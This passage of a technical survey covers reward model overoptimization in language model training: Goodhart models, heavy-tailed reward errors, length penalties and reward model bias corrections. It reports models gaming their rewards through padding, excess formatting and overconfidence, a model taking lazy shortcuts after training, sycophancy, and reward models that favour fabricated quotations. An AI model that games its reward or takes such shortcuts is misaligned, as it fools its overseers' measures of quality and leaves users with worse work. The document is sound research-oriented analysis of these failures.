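Suppose the proxy equals quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that expected quality then rises with the proxy at the rate

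$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If both variances are 1, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of quality. If the proxy contains no information about quality, the rate is zero. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes something close to the second case in a legal reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features. The model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and avoided committing to an answer, but its correctness did not improve.

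Now suppose that length accounts for 0.6 of the error variance and other features for the remaining 0.4. On average, an extra point of proxy reward consists of 0.5 quality, 0.3 length error and 0.2 other error. Removing the length error leaves a total variance of 1.4, so a point now consists of $1/1.4$, or about 0.71, quality and 0.29 other error. A developer who watches only the bullet points might conclude that the penalty has produced a new exploit. In a sense it has, but each point of reward also contains more quality than before.

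With a KL budget of 0.5 nats, this fix raises average quality from 0.71 to 0.85 standard deviations. At a fixed $\beta$, length falls while quality and the other errors do not change. Under regressional Goodhart alone, a clean fix therefore never lowers quality, even when the other errors' share grows. This conclusion depends on the length error being independent of quality.

Regressional Goodhart cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls, because under these assumptions quality always rises with the proxy. In the Gaussian model, a budget of $K$ nats raises the proxy by $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. Quality therefore rises linearly in $d$, by $\sqrt{2}\,d$ times its correlation with the proxy. With both variances equal to 1, the correlation is 0.71 and the slope is 1. This slope is the same $p$ as in the best-of-n example, but $q$ is zero. The length fix raises $p$ to 1.20.

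Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the gap between $p$ and the slope of the proxy score as regressional Goodhart, and attribute $q$ mostly to extremal Goodhart. They base this interpretation on the fitted curves and did not measure individual features.

### Where the straight line stops holding

Gao and colleagues illustrate extremal Goodhart with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the model learns that longer is better in general, even though extra words stop helping beyond some length that the data never reached. They add that they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

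A small calculation shows how this can happen. Measure length $L$ in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and let its true contribution to quality be $L - 0.25L^2$. Extra length helps up to two standard deviations and hurts after that. On the reference policy's own answers, the best straight-line fit has a slope of 1 and a correlation of 0.94 with quality, so a reward model that had learned this line would look excellent on a fixed test set. If training then raises average length by $m$, quality changes by

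$$m - 0.25m^2 = \sqrt{2}\,d - 0.5\,d^2,$$

because the KL divergence is $m^2/2$. This has exactly the form of the best-of-n curve, though other mechanisms could produce the same shape. Quality peaks at 2 nats and is back at its starting level at 8.

The covariance between length and quality is 1 under the reference policy and $1 - m/2$ under the trained policy. The trained policy's covariance reaches zero at the peak and then turns negative, so the decline can't be predicted from a covariance measured before training.

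A fix can push the policy further along such a curve. Let the reward be $L + F$, where $L$ is length and $F$ is formatting, which is independent of length. Suppose that this time length has no effect on quality, while formatting contributes $F - 0.25F^2$. The fix is to remove length from the reward. The table gives the gain in quality over the reference policy at several KL budgets.

| KL budget | Length rewarded | Length removed |
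|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 2 nats | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 4 nats | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 8 nats | 0.83 | 0.00 |

Below about 2.7 nats, the fix helps because the policy uses the budget for formatting that readers find useful instead of for padding. Above that, formatting is already near or past its best level, and the freed budget makes it excessive. At 8 nats, the fix wipes out the entire gain. If the developer held $\beta$ fixed instead, neither formatting nor quality would change. The last two rows count as overcorrection under the outcome scheme because formatting carries some real information about quality and so is not a spurious feature. However, the damage came from too much formatting, not from the penalty removing anything readers needed.

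A neural network's scores need not stay linear outside its training data, so their covariances with the features can change there too. Laidlaw and colleagues observed the correlation between proxy and true reward break down in five settings, including a language model, when training optimized the proxy without regularization. For the language model, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the average true reward fell from 16.37 under the reference policy to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. A penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster for responses the reference policy would almost never write, raised it slightly more, to 16.94.

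### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, can fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

Suppose the reference policy's chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A new policy gives a total probability of 0.001 to responses scoring above 10,000 and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average reward is at least 10 points higher, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.02 nats. If the chance of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats. With heavy tails, raising the threshold and proportionally lowering the probability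 of these responses pushes the divergence towards zero while preserving the gain in average reward.

If the extreme scores come from error, quality hardly changes, because 99.9% of the responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Measuring off-target drift probably wouldn't reveal it either, since a change in one response per thousand barely affects the average number of bullet points.

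Light-tailed errors are safe if they are independent of quality. If the proxy is $V + X$, where $V$ is quality and $X$ is error, the weights $\exp((V+X)/\beta)$ split into a quality factor and an error factor, so weakening the penalty raises average quality regardless of the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that this average grows without limit if quality has no upper bound.

They also tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on 16,000 responses from a chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit with only a small KL divergence. Using the best sequence it found in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raise the average reward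 by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so it does not rule out rarer and more extreme errors.

If these reward models are typical, heavy tails do not explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues instead suspect that error and quality are dependent, because responses with large errors tend to have features that make them worse. In the length example above, the error of $0.25L^2$ is light-tailed, but quality still falls because the error is largest for answers that are too long.

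Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also note that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They created heavy tails by raising the proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, which punish large increases in a response's probability more severely, it generally rose and levelled off. Raising the reward to a power while keeping its sign doesn't change how the responses rank, so a test that only checks which of two responses scores higher would not detect the risk of collapse.

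### Newer measurements

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

They model responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. A KL budget of $K$ limits the gain to $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The data impose a separate limit, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the expected maximum of $2M$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Once $K$ passes about $\log M$, further optimization does not improve quality and risks overoptimizing.

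A test of the data limit used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n up to 8,192. With noise-free labels, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

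In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that write out a verdict instead of returning a number. They trained policies on creative writing and used a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold model. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered directly, but policies trained against them reached a lower peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate experiment, training against a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

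Policy size mattered more in Raychev and colleagues' experiments than in those of Gao and colleagues. With reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the smaller ones were still near their peaks at the end of training. Because Raychev and colleagues report these peaks in training steps rather than KL divergence, their results do not directly contradict the earlier finding.

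Their work also shows how much a gold score can fail to measure. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy opened with the same line. A different judge compared the best policies from the two kinds of training and preferred those trained with direct-answer judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

### When the proxy changes midway

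These curves all describe a proxy that stays fixed throughout a run, but a length penalty creates a new proxy with its own $p$ and $q$. In the best-of-n example, raising $p$ from 1 to 1.20 lifts the peak gold score from 1 to 1.43 if $q$ stays at 0.25. If the penalty also raises $q$ above about 0.36, the peak falls below 1. Gao and colleagues did not measure how removing a feature affects $q$.

They did extrapolate to a developer who periodically retrains the reward model on fresh feedback. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$, and $p$ and $q$ stay constant, the total gold score is

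$$d\,(p - q\log d + q\log k).$$

Retraining thus adds $q\,d\log k$ and leaves the regressional part unchanged. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with small models. In the first round the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive. Most of the gains had levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

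Starting each round from the reference policy worked best. Policies trained further from an overoptimized version were hard to recover, so adding a penalty halfway through a run may not undo the damage. These experiments differ from a targeted fix such as a length penalty, which corrects only length, because fresh comparisons can correct any feature the policy has begun to exploit.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a reward built from eight measurable features, including length, and fitted to distinguish human demonstrations from a model's own answers. When the reward was frozen, the average length of the model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By then the reward scored a human demonstration above the model's answer only about 8% of the time, far worse than chance. Refitting the weights during training kept average length near 648 tokens, and the human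 demonstration scored higher near 54% of the time. Length stayed in the reward, but its weight could change as the model's answers changed.

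## A length penalty that made a language model overconfident

A length penalty is the simplest targeted fix. Lamparth and colleagues tested one in full training runs, tracking quality and several features the penalty did not target. The penalized model gave shorter answers, as intended, but it also became slightly more confident about its answers to trivia questions and got many more of them wrong.

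### The training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which is publicly available. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied user requests. For a response with $n$ tokens, the training reward was

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Lamparth and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four times at each setting with different random seeds.

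They trained the model with GRPO, using a group of four responses to each prompt. GRPO makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Each run lasted 600 steps, with $\beta = 0.02$ and a limit of 256 tokens per response. The runs at $\lambda = 0$ are the unpenalized comparison mentioned earlier.

Lamparth and colleagues then gave every trained policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 1,000 open questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the policy had to state an answer and the probability that it was correct. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the answer matched the accepted one.

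The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bins of answers grouped by confidence, so zero is ideal. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence contains no information about correctness and 1 if every correct answer came with higher confidence than every wrong one.

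The table gives averages over the four runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
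| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| Correct answers abandoned under pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Without the penalty, calibration and trivia accuracy stayed level, as confidence did, so the changes at $\lambda = 8$ come from the penalty, or from the penalty in combination with the rest of training. The last row measures sycophancy, which here means whether the policy gives up a correct answer for a wrong one when a simulated user questions it. It shows no clear trend.

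### Why shorter answers might sound surer

Lamparth and colleagues propose that the penalty removes hedging. A phrase such as "I'm not certain, but I think" takes about eight tokens, which lowers the reward by 0.64 points at $\lambda = 8$. The hedged version then matches the unhedged one only if the reward model gives it odds of nearly two to one under the Bradley–Terry formula. Since reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, both parts of the reward would push the policy towards sounding sure.

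This explanation is plausible for chat answers, but the experiment measured the numerical confidence that the policy gives on request, after training on prompts that mostly don't ask for it. The explanation therefore requires a habit of leaving out phrases like "I think" to carry over into higher stated probabilities. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish an assertive tone from numerical confidence when they discuss earlier work.

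The explanation also covers only the smaller part of the result. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43. Rising confidence contributed 0.04 of that increase. Falling accuracy contributed the other 0.15, which the explanation doesn't cover because dropping a hedge doesn't make an answer wrong. If confidence had stayed at 0.80, the policy would still have been badly overconfident, because it was wrong so much more often.

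The fall in AUROC shows that at $\lambda = 8$ the policy had become worse at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. A uniform increase in stated probabilities alone cannot explain the fall, because it would leave AUROC unchanged.

The accuracy interval at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which is entirely below the interval for the unpenalized runs but very wide. With 1,000 questions, sampling error for a single run is only about ±0.03, so most of the width must come from differences between the four runs. Some runs probably lost far more accuracy than others, but we can't tell from the averages whether those were also the runs in which confidence rose.

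The average gap of 0.43 at $\lambda = 8$ is larger than the calibration error of 0.41, which is impossible under the usual formula if both cover the same answers. Perhaps some responses contained no usable probability and were counted as wrong but left out of the calibration error. Part of the accuracy loss would then come from failures to answer in the required form. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the penalty made the policy decline to answer more often, though they consider it unlikely.

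### Substitution or overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at $\lambda = 8$ as harmful bias substitution because true quality fell and a spurious feature changed. They measure true quality by TriviaQA accuracy and treat stated confidence as the spurious feature. They add that the steady MMLU score rules out a general loss of ability.

The scheme requires only that the two changes occur together, so the label would be the same if the penalty had damaged the policy's recall of facts for some reason unrelated to confidence, and confidence had happened to drift up by 0.04. Even a slight rise in confidence rules out overcorrection in the scheme's strict sense, which allows no drift at all. But the usual explanation for overcorrection, that the penalty removed something useful, accounts for the loss of accuracy at least as well as redirection onto confidence does.

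The label also depends on whether confidence is spurious. The unpenalized policy's more confident answers were more often right (AUROC 0.72), so its confidence carried information about correctness. But the AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions, and the definition of spurious holds the question fixed, so this result doesn't establish whether confidence is spurious. If confidence also predicted correctness among answers to the same question, it would not count as spurious, and the same data would be an overcorrection.

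The lengths in the table suggest that the penalty was too large. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average response, perhaps because the 256-token limit left little room for padding. At $\lambda = 4$, the average length was close to its starting point, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of statistical significance. Lamparth and colleagues read this as a weaker form of the same effect, but four runs could not confirm it. The damage was clear at $\lambda = 8$, when responses were 22 tokens shorter than the reference policy's. In the Gaussian model, a penalty that large rewards short answers and increases whatever tends to accompany them.

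Lamparth and colleagues recommend distinguishing the two causes of overcorrection by checking whether any weaker penalty improves quality over no penalty. They tried one weaker penalty, and it did not improve accuracy. But accuracy on TriviaQA was 0.56 both before training and after training without a penalty, so longer answers had not caused a loss that a penalty could reverse. With accuracy as the measure of quality, a penalty of any strength was therefore very unlikely to pass the test.

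A more direct check would be to regress the reward model's scores on stated confidence, controlling for length, across the policy's own answers to the same prompt. If the policy became more confident because the reward model rewards confidence, answers with higher stated confidence should score higher. Lamparth and colleagues describe this regression and expect it to confirm their reading, but they did not run it. Without it, the experiment shows that confidence rose, but not whether the reward model rewarded it.

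The theory is only a rough guide to the size of these effects. With $\beta = 0.02$ and a penalty of 0.08 points per token, each extra token would make a response about 55 times less likely at the exact optimum, other things being equal. GRPO usually rescales rewards, which would weaken this effect, but probably not enough to explain a reduction of only 34 tokens. The policies were most likely still far from the optimum after 600 steps, and longer training might have moved confidence and accuracy further in either direction.

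The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A larger policy might lose less accuracy when it shortens its answers, and a reward model whose scores did not depend on confidence would remove half of the proposed mechanism.

### No ranking to test

None of this tests the strong claim about which feature moves next. Lamparth and colleagues had reasons to expect a rise in confidence but did not rank the candidate features before training. They measured confidence and sycophancy, and of the two, confidence moved. They did not track hedging words, politeness or formatting, which may have moved more.

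The language model could have exploited other flaws in the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same reward model by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, which compared its scores with a stronger language model's judgments on rewritten answers of equal length. Ten of the 17 attributes tested raised an answer's reward score but made it worse in the stronger model's judgment. These included invented supporting details, a fabricated quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words. The audit did not test confidence, so nobody knows how it would have ranked among these attributes.

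The sycophancy results are a partial check on predicting from correlations. In the Reddit data described earlier, answers that took the poster's side were shorter, which suggests that a length penalty should increase flattery. But the penalty did not reliably change how often the policy abandoned correct answers. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that this rate was already too high to rise much, although 0.58 in the unpenalized runs leaves a good deal of room. A prediction of more sycophancy based on the Reddit correlation would therefore have been wrong on this measure, though siding with someone in a personal dispute is not the same as giving up a correct answer under pressure.

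A proper test would start by sampling several responses to each prompt from the reference policy and measuring how each feature varies with length and with the edited reward. The researcher would publish the ranking of features, then train with and without the penalty and compare the results. The sampling would take little compute compared with twelve training runs.

### Caution after a length penalty

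In the experiment mentioned earlier, excessive caution persisted despite a length penalty, which looks almost like the opposite of overconfidence. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports this caution in chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained with PPO. GPT-4 compared the models' answers during training with their answers before reinforcement learning. The trained models' win rate fell steeply late in training without a length penalty, and still fell somewhat with one, though training was steadier.

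It is unknown whether the penalty caused any of the caution, but their other results suggest that it did more good than harm. They compared plain PPO and PPO with the length penalty against a third policy, trained with their own method, which penalizes a change in the model's internal activations rather than any feature of the text. On prompts about harmlessness, with Llama3-8B as the starting model, the third policy won 78% of its comparisons against plain PPO but only 52% against PPO with the length penalty. On summarization, it won 66% and 46%. The length-penalized policy was evidently harder to beat than plain PPO, though this comparison between the two is indirect.

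The two experiments used penalties of the same form but ended differently. Miao and colleagues started from training that had gone badly wrong, and the penalty undid only some of the damage. In Lamparth and colleagues' runs, training without the penalty had hardly lengthened the answers, so the penalty had little to correct. The effect of a length penalty probably depends a good deal on how much the policy was already exploiting length.

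### When brevity competes with getting the answer right

Length penalties are also common in training reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. A program usually checks the final answer, so there is no reward model to overvalue confidence or formatting. If accuracy still falls under a length penalty without a reward model, the reason cannot be that the language model switched to another overvalued feature.

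Accuracy often does fall with a length reward. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with a length reward from the start, following a design by the developers of the Kimi models. The model's outputs soon became very short, and its accuracy became unstable or declined.

The form of the reward helps explain the collapse. For each prompt, the shortest sampled response gets a length score of 0.5, the longest gets −0.5, and the rest fall in between. Correct responses keep this score, but for wrong responses any positive score becomes zero. When the model can't yet solve a puzzle and every sampled response is wrong, only length affects the reward, so the longest response loses half a point and the shortest loses nothing. Training then teaches the model only to write shorter responses on the puzzles where it most needs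 to try something new.

Yuan and colleagues modified the penalty so that it applies only to correct responses, exempts the first 200 tokens beyond the length of the shortest correct response, and switches off whenever accuracy drops more than five points below its best level so far. The results on the logic puzzles, including those for three other length rewards, were as follows.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Final length (tokens) |
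|---|---|---|
| No length reward | 79 | 2,632 |
| Kimi's length reward, added in a second stage | 82 | 763 |
| Reward scaled by length (Arora and Zanette) | 68 | 843 |
| Penalty beyond a length limit (ThinkPrune) | 76 | 793 |
| Restricted penalty (Yuan and colleagues) | 93 | 535 |

All four methods targeted output length and cut it by more than two thirds. Their accuracy ranged from 11 points below the unpenalized model to 14 points above it. The shortest outputs were also the most accurate, so shortening in itself did not cause the losses. The gain did not fully carry over to mathematics. In one of the mathematics training setups, the restricted penalty cut average length during training by 33% and left accuracy about the same, at 48% against 47%.

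*DLER* (2025) goes further and attributes the accuracy losses in earlier work to poor reinforcement learning technique, not to the length penalty. It uses the crudest penalty, which gives zero reward to any response over a fixed limit. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) blames the reward itself, partly because a standard penalty is poorly matched to the difficulty of the problem. The two papers disagree about the cause, but both imply that a developer can repair the damage while still training for shorter answers.

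This makes overcorrection a more serious rival explanation for the trivia result. Lamparth and colleagues penalized every token of every response, good or bad, from the first step, which is the kind of constant pressure that Yuan and colleagues found harmful. The Lamparth runs without a penalty show that the optimizer did no harm by itself, but they don't show that a gentler penalty schedule would have done the same harm. A useful follow-up would shorten responses to 170 tokens with a restricted penalty and test whether confidence still rises and accuracy still falls. No program can verify that a chat response is correct, so the restriction would need some other condition, such as a minimum score from the reward model.

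### More faithful, and lazier

A length penalty can also have welcome side effects. Experiments with three reasoning models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with a penalty on long correct answers, suggest that a model's written reasoning can become shorter and still include what people monitoring it need to see, despite concerns that it would not.

The test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a Stanford professor favours one of the options. When a model switches to the hinted option, its reasoning counts as faithful if it cites the hint as a reason. Faithful reasoning became more common as the penalty got stronger, roughly in proportion to how much the model had shortened its reasoning on mathematics problems. When asked afterwards, the penalized models were also more likely to admit that the hint had influenced them.

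Arora and Zanette reported the opposite for a similar penalty, but they searched the reasoning for words such as "professor". That search counts a model as faithful even if it mentions the professor's opinion only to set it aside, though it misses nothing else that a shorter text would probably drop. The stricter test showed faithfulness rising in Arora and Zanette's own models. Whether a length penalty has a good or bad side effect can therefore depend on how one measures the trait.

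These experiments also give a rare estimate of how much of a side effect existing correlations predict. Faithfulness varied with the length of the reasoning before any penalty. Under the strongest penalty tested, faithfulness in Qwen3-4B would have risen only about two fifths as much if the model had just chosen more often from the shorter reasoning it already produced. The other three fifths came from higher faithfulness at the same length, which no correlation measured beforehand would have predicted. The cause of this part of the increase is unknown.

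On requests involving fraud and deception, all three models also gave more flat refusals and fewer refusals with an explanation, while their overall refusal rate barely changed. One would expect this from the penalty, since a brief refusal uses fewer tokens. For the same reason, over-cautious answers might survive a length penalty in chat training, although these models became curter and hardly more cautious.

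Training with the penalty also led Qwen3-4B to take unwanted shortcuts. Before this training, when given a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single spelling mistake, the model checked it word by word and counted the errors correctly 94% of the time. Afterward its accuracy fell to 84%, and in half of its failures it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph and found no errors. In some programming tasks, it made the requested change but stopped before copying out the remaining code, which needed no edits. When the code was reordered so that a later part did need editing, the model included that part and its performance recovered. On the spelling task, telling the model to work step by step restored the word-by-word check.

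## Length corrections that pass fixed tests and fail under selection

A length penalty acts while the policy trains. A developer can instead correct the reward model beforehand and check the correction on a fixed test set, which takes much less compute because it needs no training run. But a correction can remove the link between length and score across a whole test set and still leave longer answers scoring too high or too low against other answers to the same prompt.

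### How much of the reward was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from training on a learned reward came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human-labeled long answers to open questions), Stack (technical answers ranked by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated labels). On WebGPT, training raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens.

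"A Long Way to Go" sorted answers from before and after training into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from moving to longer answers. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow. The 2% figure is uncertain because few of the trained WebGPT answers were short enough to share a band with the untrained ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT share was 15%.

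Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. A panel of simulated judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward model had won 58%, 58% and 63%. Training for length evidently changed something besides length that the judges liked, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52%, even though these picks were longer than the length-trained answers on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

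One of their corrections balanced the data by dropping preference pairs until the preferred answer was shorter by a given margin as often as it was longer by that margin. The correlations below are computed across eight answers to the same prompt, and the last column gives the new policy's win rate against one trained on the original reward.

| Dataset | Accuracy, before and after | Correlation of score with length, before and after | Win rate |
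|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 | None (training failed) |
| Stack | 70%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 | 57% |
| RLCD | 80%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 | 44% |

On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model's accuracy barely above chance and below the 55.7% achieved by always choosing the longer answer. Part of the loss is unsurprising, because balancing discards data and, if the test pairs favour longer answers as the training pairs do, a model that ignores length misses a useful cue. On Stack, test accuracy also fell by eight points, which would have been a reason to reject the correction, but the policy trained on the balanced reward beat the standard one with answers shorter than the starting model's.

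The loss of accuracy on WebGPT also varies between experiments. Lamparth and colleagues note that Bu and colleagues lost only 3.2 points when they balanced the same dataset. Even so, GPT-4o preferred their policy to the standard one in only 25% of comparisons and preferred the standard one in 45%. Their policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting model, so the correction had probably gone too far.

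### Reward models that now punish length

Developers of newer reward models have curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another* (March 2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested whether this had worked. They tested four recent reward models and one from 2023 based on the language model DeBERTa. One of the recent models was the Skywork model used in the length-penalty runs that made a policy overconfident.

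The test used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer and a wrong one, averaging 171 and 184 words, and then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model that rewards correctness should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer has been expanded.

None of the five models was unaffected by length. The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the correct answer was concise and much better when it was padded, so it was mostly responding to length. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to pick the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Most readers would prefer a 477-word correct answer to a grade-school sum over a wrong one.

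Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the curated data. That is plausible, but they compared different reward models, not one model trained with and without the curation. If they are right, the correction reversed the sign of the old feature's effect on reward and did not make the reward model rely on a new feature.

The sign of the length bias also depends on which answers are scored. The Skywork model built on Llama gave padded answers lower scores in the maths test, but on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, its scores still rose with length (rank correlation 0.27). A single figure for length bias therefore partly reflects the choice of test set.

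Fein and colleagues also found a bias against hedging. On questions from four benchmarks, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. When only the correct answer carried this phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. These results support half of the explanation for the overconfident policy, that its reward model was biased against hedges, but they don't show that training exploited this bias.

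### Removing a direction from the reward model

To correct these biases, Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activations. Just before the final layer, the model represents a response as a long list of numbers, $h$. They average $h$ over verbose correct answers, subtract its average over concise ones, and scale the difference to length one. The result is a direction $p$ that roughly encodes verbosity. They then replace $h$ with

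$$h - (p \cdot h)\,p,$$

which deletes whatever part of $h$ lies along that direction, and let the final layer compute the score as usual.

If the final layer is a weighted sum, $w \cdot h$, the edit changes the score by $-(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$. This is a length penalty, but it applies to the model's internal representation of verbosity rather than to the token count, and the model's weights set its size. The edit lowers the reward for long answers when the model rewards verbosity ($w \cdot p > 0$) and raises it when the model punishes verbosity ($w \cdot p < 0$).

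The results fit this account. On RewardBench 2, the edit cut the DeBERTa model's rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07, while the Skywork model's rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. In the maths test, it narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers for both kinds of model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count any loss under five points as acceptable. That threshold is generous, since about five points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

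Deleting a direction can also delete information, and an edit that repairs one reward model can overcorrect another at the same strength. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had ranked the answers correctly. For one Skywork model, fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama-based Skywork model, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it at 0.35.

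The method could not cleanly remove some biases. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models then sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without making the models less willing to agree with users who were right, or causing some other side effect. Fein and colleagues put sensitivity to writing style in the same class. Every reward model scored text typical of particular language models somewhat higher or lower, with correlations of about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 in the worst cases. These biases remain after a developer has removed those for length and hedging, though Fein and colleagues did not train policies to see whether training would exploit them.

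### Correlations between prompts and within them

Huang and colleagues (2025) use a simpler correction that needs no access to the model's activations. They plot reward against length for a large set of responses, fit a smooth curve, and subtract the curve from the scores. This calibration almost guarantees that scores across the whole set hardly vary with length.

But the curve combines answers to all prompts, while best-of-n and reinforcement learning compare answers to the same prompt. A made-up example with two prompts shows how this can go wrong.

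| Prompt | Length in tokens | Original score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Recipe question | 200 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Tax question | 300 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Tax question | 400 | 3.6 | −0.2 |

Across all four responses, length and the original score correlate at 0.93, and the best-fit line rises by one point per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line gives the scores in the last column, whose correlation with length is exactly zero, so the correction would look completely successful in a test on the pooled responses.

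Most of the original correlation, however, came from the tax question having both longer answers and higher scores. Within each prompt, the longer answer led by only 0.2 points before calibration and trails by 0.8 after it, so best-of-two selection switches from the longer answer to the shorter one on both questions. If the developer had first subtracted each prompt's average from the lengths and scores, the fitted slope would have been 0.2 points per 100 tokens and the correction would have removed the preference exactly.

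### Choosing the best of 64

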